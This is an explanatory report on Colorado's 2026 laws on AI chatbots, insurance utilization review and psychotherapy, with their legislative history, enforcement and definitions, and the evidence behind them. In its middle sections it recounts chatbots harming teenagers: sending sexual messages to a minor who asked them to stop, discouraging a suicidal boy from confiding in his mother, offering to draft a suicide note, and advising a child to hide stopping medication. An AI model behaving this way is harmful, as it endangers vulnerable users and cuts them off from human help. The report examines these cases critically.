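# Colorado's 2026 laws on AI in health insurance, therapy and chatbots

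## What did Colorado lawmakers pass in May 2026?

In the last days of its 2026 session, which ended on May 13, Colorado's legislature passed three bills that regulate particular uses of artificial intelligence. House Bill 26-1139 governs health insurers that use AI to decide whether to cover care. House Bill 26-1195 limits what psychotherapists may do with AI and how companies may describe AI products to people seeking help. House Bill 26-1263 places duties on companies that offer chatbots to the public, with extra duties toward users under 18. Governor Jared Polis signed all three between May 29 and June 3.

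The Gazette's *Colorado legislature pushes AI rules targeting health care, therapy and chatbots* (2026), a newspaper report from the final week of the session, described lawmakers "rushing a trio" of AI bills to the governor. All three bills had started in the House in February, but none reached the Senate before April 29. The insurance bill cleared the House on March 16, but the Senate didn't take it up for seven weeks. The Senate gave all three bills final approval on May 11.

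### The three laws

The chatbot law applies to conversational AI services, which it defines as AI systems open to the general public that primarily simulate human conversation, with some exceptions. The operator is the person or company that makes the service available. According to the Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), operators must estimate users' ages, disclose that the service is AI, and follow a protocol when a user mentions suicide or self-harm. For minors, they must also take "technically feasible measures" against sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence.

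The Colorado General Assembly's insurance law, *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, lets health insurers use AI to speed up approvals and to help with utilization review, the check on whether requested care is medically necessary and covered. Insurers may not deny care as medically unnecessary based only on an AI system's output; a qualified human must review and approve the denial. The act also bars insurers, Medicaid and the state's children's health plan from paying for psychotherapy conducted by an AI system.

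The therapy law applies first to regulated professionals, meaning anyone who may lawfully provide psychotherapy in Colorado. They may not let an AI system conduct therapeutic communication with a client (in effect, psychotherapy in a clinical or professional setting) unless they take part in real time, and they must review and approve any treatment plan the system generates. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), the act also makes it a deceptive trade practice to represent that an AI system provides psychotherapy.

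| | HB26-1263 (chatbots) | HB26-1139 (health insurance) | HB26-1195 (psychotherapy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sponsors | Sean Camacho (D), Javier Mabrey (D) | Junie Joseph (D), Sheila Lieder (D) | Gretchen Rydin (D), Javier Mabrey (D) |
| Senate sponsors | John Carson (R), Iman Jodeh (D) | Lisa Cutter (D), Lindsey Daugherty (D) | Judy Amabile (D), Kyle Mullica (D) |
| House vote | 40–24, April 21 | 47–15, March 16 | 62–0, April 16 |
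| Senate vote | 24–11, May 11 | 32–3, May 11 | 33–2, May 11 |
| Final House vote on the Senate's version | 42–22, May 12 | None needed | 64–0, May 12 |
| Governor signed | May 29, 2026 | June 2, 2026 | June 3, 2026 |
| Formal effective date | August 12, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 12, 2026 |
| Duties begin | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 12, 2026 |

Only two legislators, both Republican senators, voted against the therapy bill. Rydin, one of its sponsors, is a licensed clinical social worker and therapist. The Gazette reported that 13 Republicans and two Democrats opposed the insurance bill in the House, as did three Republicans in the Senate. Lieder had argued for that bill on grounds of accountability, asking who answers for a decision when an automated system makes it. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' press release *Bills to Establish Guardrails for AI Chatbots, AI in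 Healthcare Pass Committee*, Cutter asserted that AI was already denying Coloradans life-saving care without human oversight. The release includes no case or figure to support this claim.

Only the chatbot bill was contested. Carson, the only Republican among the bills' prime sponsors, sponsored it, but every House Republican who voted on April 21 opposed it, as did two Democrats.

Some sources on these laws contain errors. The Gazette in one place gives the therapy bill the insurance bill's number, and the Senate Democrats' release quotes Cutter calling the insurance bill "HB26-1136". The Colorado Attorney General's web page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, dates the chatbot law's signing to July 1, but the legislature's record and the attorney general's own formal statement on the rules both give May 29. A staff overview, Vivek (2026), in *Information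 Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that HB26-1139 forbids mental health providers to bill for AI services, but the enacted text restricts only payers.

### How the chatbot bill became law

A Colorado bill has to clear the same stages in each chamber. HB26-1263 went through all of them.

Sponsors introduced the chatbot bill in the House on February 19, and the House sent it to the Committee on Business Affairs and Labor. Many bills fail in committee, as one on who owns farm data did that session. On March 26 the committee adopted four amendments to the chatbot bill and voted 10–3 to advance it.

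The bill then went to second reading, when the whole chamber debates a bill and may amend it. The House postponed it on March 31 and held it on April 20. Members adopted four more amendments and rejected five, and a further attempt to change the bill failed on a recorded vote of 23–40. Passage requires a recorded vote on a later day, called third reading, and the support of 33 of the 65 House members. The bill passed on April 21 with 40 votes.

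HB26-1263 then reached the Senate on May 4 and went to the Committee on Business, Labor, and Technology. Jodeh and Carson presented it there the next day, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026), and the committee added two amendments and approved it 5–0. At second reading on May 8, the Senate adopted four more amendments, although senators of both parties complained that the bill had become too lenient on technology companies. The Senate passed it 24–11 on May 11.

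Because the Senate had amended the bill, the House had to vote on it again, and did so on May 12, the day before adjournment. Members first voted 48–16 to concur, which means accepting the Senate's changes. Had they refused, the usual next step would have been a conference committee to negotiate a common text. They then voted 42–22 to repass the bill as amended. The two counts can differ because a member may prefer the Senate's version to the earlier one and still oppose the bill. HB26-1139 skipped this stage because the Senate had not changed it.

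Governor Polis had 30 days after the session to act on the bills on his desk, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). He vetoed one technology bill, HB26-1210, which would have restricted the use of surveillance data to set prices and wages. But he signed the chatbot bill on May 29, the day after it reached him, joined by students and community groups that had campaigned for it. The same day, Healthier Colorado, an advocacy group that supported the bill, published *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026). Several senators who had watched the bill being amended would not have agreed with that title.

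### Two kinds of starting date

Most new Colorado laws cannot take effect until 90 days after the legislature adjourns. During that period, opponents can collect signatures to force a statewide vote. Legislators can avoid the wait by adding a safety clause, which declares that the law is immediately necessary for public peace, health or safety. None of the three AI bills included one, so the earliest any of them could take effect was August 12, 2026.

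The therapy law has applied since that date. The chatbot law took effect the same day, but its duties start later. Operators' obligations begin on January 1, 2027, and their first annual reports are due on July 1, 2027, according to the final fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). The insurance law both takes effect and starts to apply on January 1, 2027, but its ban on paying for AI-conducted therapy covers private health plans only when carriers issue or renew them on or after that date.

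### The Consumer Protection Act and the attorney general

The Colorado Consumer Protection Act is the state's general law against deceptive trade practices, such as false advertising. Legislators often extend it by declaring new conduct to be a deceptive practice. They don't need to create a new enforcement system, because the attorney general can already investigate such practices and sue offenders. A court may order a civil penalty of up to $20,000 for each violation, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1195* (2026), and more if a business then defies a court order. Local district attorneys can also bring these cases, but the legislature's analysts expect the attorney general to handle most of them.

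The chatbot law is part of this act, so Attorney General Phil Weiser's office enforces it. The office will also receive and publish the operators' annual reports, and it can write rules that add detail to the law's general terms. HB26-1263 did not require Weiser to write rules, but he chose to because he thought companies needed clearer instructions, particularly about the reports. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) explains the purpose of the first draft, which the office filed on August 11. A revised draft followed on October 6 and a public hearing on October 26.

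A letter accompanying the revised draft said that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Business groups wanted a firmer commitment. Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, that such a statement binds nobody in future and leaves the key words undefined. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations under them. The objection has some force, since the final rules were due only shortly before January 1. Much of the law's early effect therefore depends on the attorney general's choices. The office gets no new money for the work, as the fiscal notes on the chatbot and therapy laws both assume that existing staff will absorb it.

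The therapy law makes misleading claims about AI products subject to the Consumer Protection Act. State licensing boards discipline therapists who misuse AI and can fine a licensee up to $5,000 per violation. The insurance law, which is part of the insurance code, requires companies that use AI in utilization review to describe their systems in writing to the state Division of Insurance or, for some public programs, to one of two other state departments.

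### The broader law: SB26-189

The same legislature also replaced Colorado's general AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, which it had passed in 2024. That law regulated "high-risk" AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment that results from automated decisions. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the original and its replacement, told CBS News that the first attempt "was pretty aggressive". The legislature replaced it weeks before it was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The new bill, SB26-189, moved even faster than the other three. Lawmakers introduced it on May 1, the Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14.

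SB26-189 covers automated decision-making technology, software that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output used in a decision about someone. Its duties apply when that output materially influences a "consequential decision" about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. For example, from January 1, 2027, an employer that uses software to score job applicants must give notice that it does so. If it rejects an applicant partly because of the score, it must explain in plain language, within 30 days of the rejection, what part the software played. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider. The attorney general enforces the law through the Consumer Protection Act, but until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation. According to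 Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law's start.

SB26-189 covers certain kinds of decisions in any industry, while each of the other three laws regulates a particular product, profession or business practice more closely. In health insurance, for example, SB26-189 lets a person request human review after an adverse decision and get it "to the extent commercially reasonable", whereas HB26-1139 requires a human to approve a denial before the carrier issues it. Chatbots mostly fall outside SB26-189 because the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* exempts tools that converse with consumers if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. A separate law covers chatbots that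 draw teenagers into sexual conversations, since those conversations involve no decision about a loan or a job.

HB26-1139 takes its definition of an "artificial intelligence system" from section 6-1-1701(2) of the state's statutes, but SB26-189 had rewritten that section by the time Polis signed HB26-1139 on June 2. Subsection (2) now defines automated decision-making technology instead. The new definition works well enough for software that scores requests for care, but less well for the ban on paying for AI-conducted therapy, because it contains the exemption for conversational tools, which might cover a therapy chatbot. A court would probably look to what legislators plainly meant, but a one-line correction from the legislature would be safer.

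## What harms prompted the chatbot bill, and how strong is the evidence?

Sean Camacho, one of the bill's House sponsors, told The Colorado Sun (2026) that he introduced HB26-1263 after an outcry from constituents. Some had reported that chatbots "sexually groomed" their children, who then harmed themselves. Lawmakers also pointed to three teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Only one, Juliana Peralta, lived in Colorado. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, had asked legislators for a law on chatbots, but she thought this bill was too weak, and the Colorado General Assembly's hearing records list her as a witness against it in both chambers.

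### Juliana Peralta

Juliana, a 13-year-old from Thornton, near Denver, downloaded Character.AI in August 2023. The app offers chatbots that play characters, most of them created by users. Apple's App Store rated it for ages 12 and up at the time, so she didn't need a parent's approval, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. She died that November, less than three months after opening her account. Her parents learned of the app only when police searched her phone.

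Reporters from the programme *60 Minutes* read more than 300 pages of Juliana's conversations with Hero, a bot based on a video game character, for CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide*. Juliana first talked about friends and difficult classes, and later told Hero 55 times that she felt suicidal. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that, according to the logs, other bots introduced uninvited sexual content. Montoya told NPR that Juliana at first replied with messages such as "I'd like it if you stopped", and later began to reciprocate.

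Montoya described Hero's replies to her daughter's suicidal messages in CBS News' *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide*. She called them pep talks: the bot told Juliana not to talk like that and promised always to be there for her. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) quotes a similar message, in which the bot offered "to lend an ear". The family says that the app never directed her to help or alerted anyone. (In the United States, anyone in crisis can call or text 988.)

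The chats with Hero that the public has seen suggest that the bot failed Juliana by keeping up an affectionate conversation when she needed urgent help from an adult. None of its replies in those chats urged her to die. Senator Iman Jodeh, a sponsor, spoke of a different failure in the Colorado Senate Democrats' release, citing cases in which chatbots "encourage children to commit suicide".

Her parents go further and blame the app for her decline. They say that she had only mild anxiety before, and Montoya believes that shame over the sexual conversations led to what Juliana later confided to Hero. Their lawsuit alleges that Character.AI's developer deliberately designed its bots to foster dependency and isolate children from their families. It also cites a phrase that Juliana repeated in her journal, "I will shift", as a sign that she expected to join the character by dying. The timing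 fits the family's account, but the logs alone can't rule out that Juliana was already becoming unwell and turned to the chatbot more often as a result.

Character.AI expressed sympathy and told CBS News that it invested "tremendous resources" in safety, but did not address particular messages. Google, which the family also sued, said that the two companies were unrelated and that it had never helped design or manage Character.AI's technology. Google did pay $2.7 billion to license that technology and rehire the founders in 2024, after Juliana's death.

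The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), a law firm that represents families suing technology companies, announced the Peralta suit on September 16, 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle it and several other suits. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that they did not disclose the terms or admit liability. That June, CBS News' *Colorado AI chatbot bill signed into law restricting interactions with children* still described Montoya as suing the company, but NPR's later article lists her family among those that had settled. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether the app caused Juliana's death.

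### The two cases in the sponsors' press releases

Colorado House Democrats' *AI Chatbot Protections Bill Passes Committee* (2026) described two other deaths without naming anyone, and the Senate Democrats repeated the passage in May. The details match Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025, and Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in February 2024.

Adam used ChatGPT for schoolwork before he began to confide in it. His parents found the conversations on his phone and quoted from them in their August 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI. In one message, ChatGPT told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to his mother. In another, it offered to draft a suicide note. The press releases' account of the case is therefore based on the chatbot's messages, although the family chose which passages to quote. His parents also allege that OpenAI rushed the model's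 release and designed it to encourage emotional reliance.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its formal answer in November 2025, the company said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken the terms of use, partly by getting around its safeguards. These points don't contradict the messages the family quoted, since ChatGPT could refer him to help in one message and give a dangerous reply in the next. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

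The Raine suit against OpenAI was still pending in September 2026, according to NPR. On October 14, eight state attorneys general, not including Colorado's, announced separate but coordinated suits against the company (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

Sewell Setzer spent months talking to Character.AI bots, mainly one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. The messages she quoted include sexual role play and a last exchange in which the bot asked him to "come home" to it. She reads this as encouragement to die. The words are ambiguous on their own, and the bot had objected in an earlier conversation when he spoke of suicide. But Sewell had already told it about his suicidal thoughts, so a careful human in its place would have seen the danger. Garcia also alleged that a bot had passed itself off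 as a licensed psychotherapist, and the press releases took that detail from her allegation.

Character.AI disputed part of the sexual content. Jerry Ruoti, then its head of trust and safety, said in October 2024 that the user had rewritten some of the bot's responses to make them explicit, which the app allowed. That defence doesn't apply to the final exchange. A federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025, and the companies agreed to settle it and other cases the following January. The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

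Character.AI's developer filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and on November 4 the court approved rules for bidding on its assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In late 2025 the company had announced that users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse that restriction, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). One practical argument for requiring such safeguards by law is that voluntary ones may not survive a sale.

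### A test with adults posing as children, and a case that doesn't belong

At the bill's first hearing, a witness cited an investigation by two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative. The witness said users who identified themselves as minors encountered a harmful interaction every five minutes, according to Colorado Newsline's *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids*. The users were adult researchers posing as children. They logged 50 hours of conversation with Character.AI bots and counted more than 600 harmful interactions. One bot, told it was talking to a 13-year-old, advised her to stop taking antidepressants and explained how to hide this from her mother.

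The investigation is good evidence that the bots would produce such material for a user who appeared to be a child. But the researchers were looking for harm and chose the characters and topics themselves, so the figure of one every five minutes is not an estimate of what ordinary children encounter. They also finished before the company announced its restrictions on minors.

The Gazette's *Governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026) reports another death, that of Annalee Schott, an 18-year-old from Merino who took her life in 2020 "after using a chatbot". She died before Character.AI's founders started their company in November 2021 and before OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later. Simpler chatbots existed in 2020, but her parents have attributed her death to something else.

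Annalee died on November 15, 2020. In Denver7's *Are social media companies legally responsible if their algorithms serve harmful content*, her mother, Lori Schott, described journals in which Annalee wrote that she didn't measure up to her friends on social media. Screenshots of Annalee's TikTok account suggested that the app had begun filling her feed with content about self-harm and suicide. Lori cited Instagram's and TikTok's algorithms in Denver7's *Grieving parents push for social media changes*, and Young (2024) wrote in *Outrage at Big Tech Has Reached a Critical Point* that both parents held TikTok responsible. The Schotts did oppose HB26-1263, and Lori testified against it in the Senate. The Gazette apparently mistook them for parents in a chatbot case because they had joined a campaign with parents who were in such cases.

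### How many young people use chatbots?

Supporters of the bill argued that these cases deserved attention because so many teenagers use the technology. Healthier Colorado's *Colorado General Assembly Sends Conversational AI Safety Bill to Governor's Desk* (2026) said that nearly two-thirds of American teenagers use AI chatbots, about one in three use them daily, and 16% use AI "almost constantly".

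The first two figures come from the Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*. Pew surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 between September 25 and October 9, 2025, and found that 64% used AI chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. Healthier Colorado misstated the third figure. Pew's 16% combines teenagers who use chatbots "several times a day" with those who use them "almost constantly".

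This use includes homework. In the same Pew survey, more than half of teenagers said they had used chatbots for schoolwork, and 12% said they had used them for emotional support or advice. Only 9% used Character.AI, compared with 59% who used ChatGPT.

Another number in the debate is that one in eight people aged 12 to 21 have sought mental health advice from a chatbot. It comes from *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, for which McBain, Bozick, Diliberti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people in February and March 2025. In the survey, 13.1% said they had used a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. Among those aged 18 to 21, the share was 22%. About 93% of those who had sought advice found it somewhat or very helpful.

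The phrase "mental health advice" in that question is broad enough to cover both a student who asks how to calm down before an exam and someone in a suicidal crisis. The respondents' satisfaction is also weak evidence of safety, because people can like advice that does them no good. Healthier Colorado cited a national study for the further claim that chatbots had never directed more than 40% of young people seeking such advice to professional help or crisis resources. How much that figure matters depends on how many of them needed a referral, which isn't in the press release.

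CBS News reported that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion, much higher than Pew's 9% for Character.AI. The figure matches *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents on media. About half of the respondents used companions regularly, but the 72% includes anyone who had tried one even once. The definition of a companion could also include a general assistant such as ChatGPT if the teenager used it for personal conversation. The difference from Pew's figure comes mostly from these definitions, and neither survey measured harm.

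### Do chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent?

Researchers have tested this in experiments, although almost entirely with adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest, run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 adults to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants used the chatbot daily for four weeks.

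By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Those who chose to spend more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, a result that critics of chatbots often cite. But the researchers randomised only the type of chatbot and conversation, and participants decided how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more. The experiment also lacked a group with no chatbot, so the average fall in loneliness might have happened anyway. Typical use was only about five minutes a day, far less than the hours that some of the teenagers in the lawsuits spent.

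Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the behaviour that Colorado's law restricts. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user and randomly assigned 3,532 adults to different versions. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Random assignment makes the study better evidence than any survey for the claim that a company's design choices can increase attachment. The researchers did not find that the attachment led to suicidal thinking.

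Some research has also found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports a series of experiments in which a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Over a week of daily sessions, people repeatedly felt less lonely after a conversation than before it. These are short-term effects in adults, and someone who feels better after a chat could still come to rely on the companion too much.

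*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty of them, or 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The study had no comparison group and included only people who had kept using the app. Like the lawsuits, it relies on people's own accounts of a chatbot's effects, though these accounts credit the chatbot with preventing harm rather than causing it.

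Surveys tend to find worse mental health among the heaviest AI users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang et al., 2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom donated their chat histories. People who sought companionship from the bots reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively and had little support from other people. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis et al., 2026) analysed a survey of 20,847 adults and found that daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression than other respondents. This association is modest and covers every kind of generative AI use, including work. Both studies measured use and mental health at the same time, so neither can establish which came first.

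### Why nobody knows the rate of harm

NPR counted at least 75 suits in federal and state courts over alleged harm from chatbots. Many involve children, but some concern adults. The Colorado Sun mentions a suit by the mother of a Colorado man who died after using ChatGPT. Researchers can't calculate a rate of harm from the suits, which don't show how many people used a chatbot or how many it harmed. Lawyers choose the cases with the most damaging logs, so the cases that reach court are unrepresentative. The suits could also leave out many other cases. Montoya, for example, wouldn't have connected Juliana's death with a chatbot if police hadn't examined the phone.

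Chatbot use and suicidal thinking are both common, so coincidence is a serious problem in judging whether one causes the other. In a 2023 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 20% of American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. If 64% of students used chatbots and chatbots had no effect on suicidal thoughts, about 13% of students, or some two million teenagers nationwide, would still belong to both groups. A few of them would die by suicide each year after long conversations with chatbots.

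OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that came to more than a million people a week. The estimate gives a sense of how often people at risk talk to chatbots, but OpenAI could not tell how many of them ChatGPT had helped, harmed or left unaffected.

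Chat logs that contain harmful messages are harder to dismiss as coincidence. A chatbot that discourages a suicidal boy from talking to his mother, or sends sexual messages to a girl who has asked it to stop, has failed whether or not it caused a death. The logs therefore support the law's specific duties more strongly than they support the broader claim that chatbots are increasing youth suicide.

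Average results can't settle that broader claim either, because a chatbot might comfort most lonely users a little and put a few in serious danger. The experiments enrolled too few people to detect an effect on a rare outcome such as suicide, and researchers could not ethically assign vulnerable children to a chatbot they suspected of causing it. A better study would follow many thousands of teenagers from before they begin heavy use and, with their consent, compare their chat logs with their health records. The companies that hold the logs would have to cooperate, and several are now defending lawsuits over those chats.

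## Which chatbots does the law cover, and how must companies identify minors?

HB26-1263 almost certainly covers Character.AI and ChatGPT, which were both involved in the deaths that legislators discussed. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted law, a conversational AI service is an AI system that is accessible to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through "adaptive textual, visual, or aural communications".

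### The definition, phrase by phrase

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the attorney general's draft of August 11, would treat a service as accessible to the general public even if people have to register, subscribe or pay for it. The draft would not count a system that a company provides only to its own staff through a restricted login. The final rules could change these details.

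The word "primarily" is harder to apply. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT primarily produces information or finished work, such as code, meal plans and letters, and that conversation is only how people ask for it. That argument is weak because the law exempts customer-service bots, developers' tools and characters in video games. Legislators would have had little reason to exempt those if the definition covered only companion chatbots.

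Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), lawyers at the firm DLA Piper, compared twelve state laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* and found that most cover only bots that have humanlike features and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader language about simulated conversation.

The word "adaptive" appears in the House's text of April 20 but not in the official summary of the original bill. Neither the House's text nor the August draft defines it. In ordinary use it suggests replies that change with what the user says, which would exclude a recorded telephone menu. It might also exclude a bot that offers only fixed buttons, but the draft rules deal with such bots under one of the exceptions, so a company would be unwise to rely on the word alone.

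### Who is the operator?

An operator is any person or entity that develops a service and makes it publicly available, or that offers one to a consumer. A service can have two operators. If a toy maker licenses a talking character from an AI developer, the toy maker is an operator because it offers the service to consumers. The developer would probably be one too under the August draft, which counts licensing a service to a third party as making it publicly available.

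The House version of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), excluded app stores and search engines that merely provide access to a service. The Senate committee kept that exclusion but rewrote the rest of the definition of an operator. Apple therefore wouldn't become an operator by listing Character.AI in its App Store, though it could be one for its own chatbot. The committee also added the word "person", which raises the question of whether users who create characters on Character.AI are operators. They probably aren't, since the company develops the underlying system and offers it to consumers.

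### The exceptions

The House's text listed eleven exceptions, and the Senate committee added a twelfth on May 5. The attorney general's draft rules cite the enacted exceptions by the same numbers. A product that fits any one of them is exempt. The title of Fox and Shah (2026), *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*, suggests that the law's effect may depend heavily on these exceptions.

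Several exceptions depend on a product's purpose or customers, regardless of what it can produce. They cover tools for developers and researchers, tools marketed to businesses for work such as analysis or training, and systems that a business uses only internally. The same model can therefore be exempt as an employer's internal assistant but covered when the assistant is offered to the public. Under the August draft, the factors for business tools would be whether any consumer can use the interface, whom the company markets the tool to, and whether it was designed around specific business functions.

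The law also exempts bots whose primary purpose is shopping, orders, payments, returns or customer support. This exemption has no other conditions, so it applies even if a shop's bot responds badly to a suicidal customer.

A bot on a "narrow and discrete topic" must meet a stricter test. It is exempt only if it cannot generate sexually explicit material or maintain dialogue about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Camacho added this condition on the House floor (Colorado General Assembly, *House Floor Amendment* L.008), and the enacted law includes it. In a July letter to the attorney general, the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy non-profit, described the condition as also covering dialogue about harm to others (FPF, 2026). The August draft does not mention such dialogue.

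The word "cannot" could keep many modern bots from qualifying for this exception. A bot with scripted answers can't stray into the forbidden subjects, but one built on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, often can, even if its maker has instructed it to discuss only algebra. If "cannot" means that no user could ever get such a reply, few of these bots will qualify. A court might instead ask whether the maker had blocked the subjects effectively, but the draft repeats the word without defining it. A suicide-prevention bot couldn't use the exception under either reading, because it is meant to have the conversations that the condition forbids.

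FPF also asked what counts as a narrow topic. It thought a bot for billing questions or appointments clearly qualified and an open-ended wellness assistant probably didn't. Tutoring tools and workplace assistants were harder to classify, because they may start with a narrow purpose but adapt to the user and remember earlier conversations.

Voice and text assistants for consumer devices, such as smart speakers, had to meet the same condition in the House's text. The Senate committee then changed one word, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* L.019. To be exempt, an assistant must still be unable to generate sexually explicit material, but it must now be unable to "encourage" dialogue about suicide or self-harm, rather than unable to "maintain" it. There is a sensible case for the change, because an assistant that gives a suicidal user a hotline number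 and a few kind words might be maintaining a dialogue, and it shouldn't lose its exemption for that. But the new wording also exempts an assistant that discusses suicide at length, as long as it doesn't encourage the discussion.

The law exempts video game characters that talk only about the game, and a similar exception covers theme parks. Under the August draft, having a chatbot as the main or only component of a game would count against the operator, which would make it difficult to relabel a companion app as a game. The bot that Juliana Peralta confided in played a video game character, but it belonged to a chat app and would not have qualified for the exemption.

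Two further exceptions cover chatbots used by hospitals, health insurers and certain other health-care organisations, regardless of content. They would usually not cover a wellness app sold directly to consumers. School tools are exempt if they serve "specific and limited" purposes and were not designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence. The House had also required these tools to be "narrowly tailored", but the Senate committee deleted those words. It isn't clear whether a tutoring app that a student uses at home counts as a tool "in a school setting".

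### Features inside other software

The twelfth exception covers a feature within another application if the feature is not designed for emotional companionship or dependence, and is neither a conversational AI service nor part of a social media platform. Read literally, this is circular, because a feature needs an exception only if it would otherwise be a conversational AI service, and this exception excludes conversational AI services.

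Courts generally avoid readings that leave a provision with no effect. They could do so here by applying the phrase to the surrounding application. The exception would then cover a chat feature in a word processor, because the word processor is not a chatbot, but a company could not exempt part of a chatbot by calling it a feature.

The ban on emotional companionship could also apply to ordinary products. Under the August draft, the factors for deciding whether a feature was designed for companionship would include whether it remembers past conversations, whether users can name it, and whether its maker failed to address sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. Many office assistants remember a user's preferences, but no single factor is decisive, so memory alone shouldn't be enough to classify a spreadsheet assistant as a companion. However, one factor in judging dependence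 would be whether safeguards still worked after an update. A feature might therefore lose its exemption because the underlying model changed, even if nobody had redesigned the feature.

The table applies the definition and exceptions to some familiar products.

| Product | Does the law cover it? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant such as ChatGPT | Almost certainly | The public version converses on any subject, and no exception fits it |
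| Companion app | Yes | Conversation is its main purpose |
| Shop's help bot | No | The customer-service exception has no condition on content |
| Smart speaker | Usually not, but unclear for assistants that converse freely | It must be unable to generate sexually explicit material or encourage dialogue about self-harm |
| Chat assistant in a social media app | Probably | The exception for features inside other software excludes social media |
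| AI feature in an office application | Usually not, but unclear if it chats and remembers the user | It may qualify as a business tool or as a feature without a companionship design |

A social media feature must still meet the basic definition to be covered. A tool that writes photo captions, for instance, doesn't primarily simulate conversation, so the law wouldn't cover it even on a social network.

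### The duty to estimate age

Operators must use "commercially reasonable methods or generally accepted methods" to estimate the age of people who open accounts and of other users. Estimating other users' ages matters because some chatbots work without an account and children borrow their parents' accounts.

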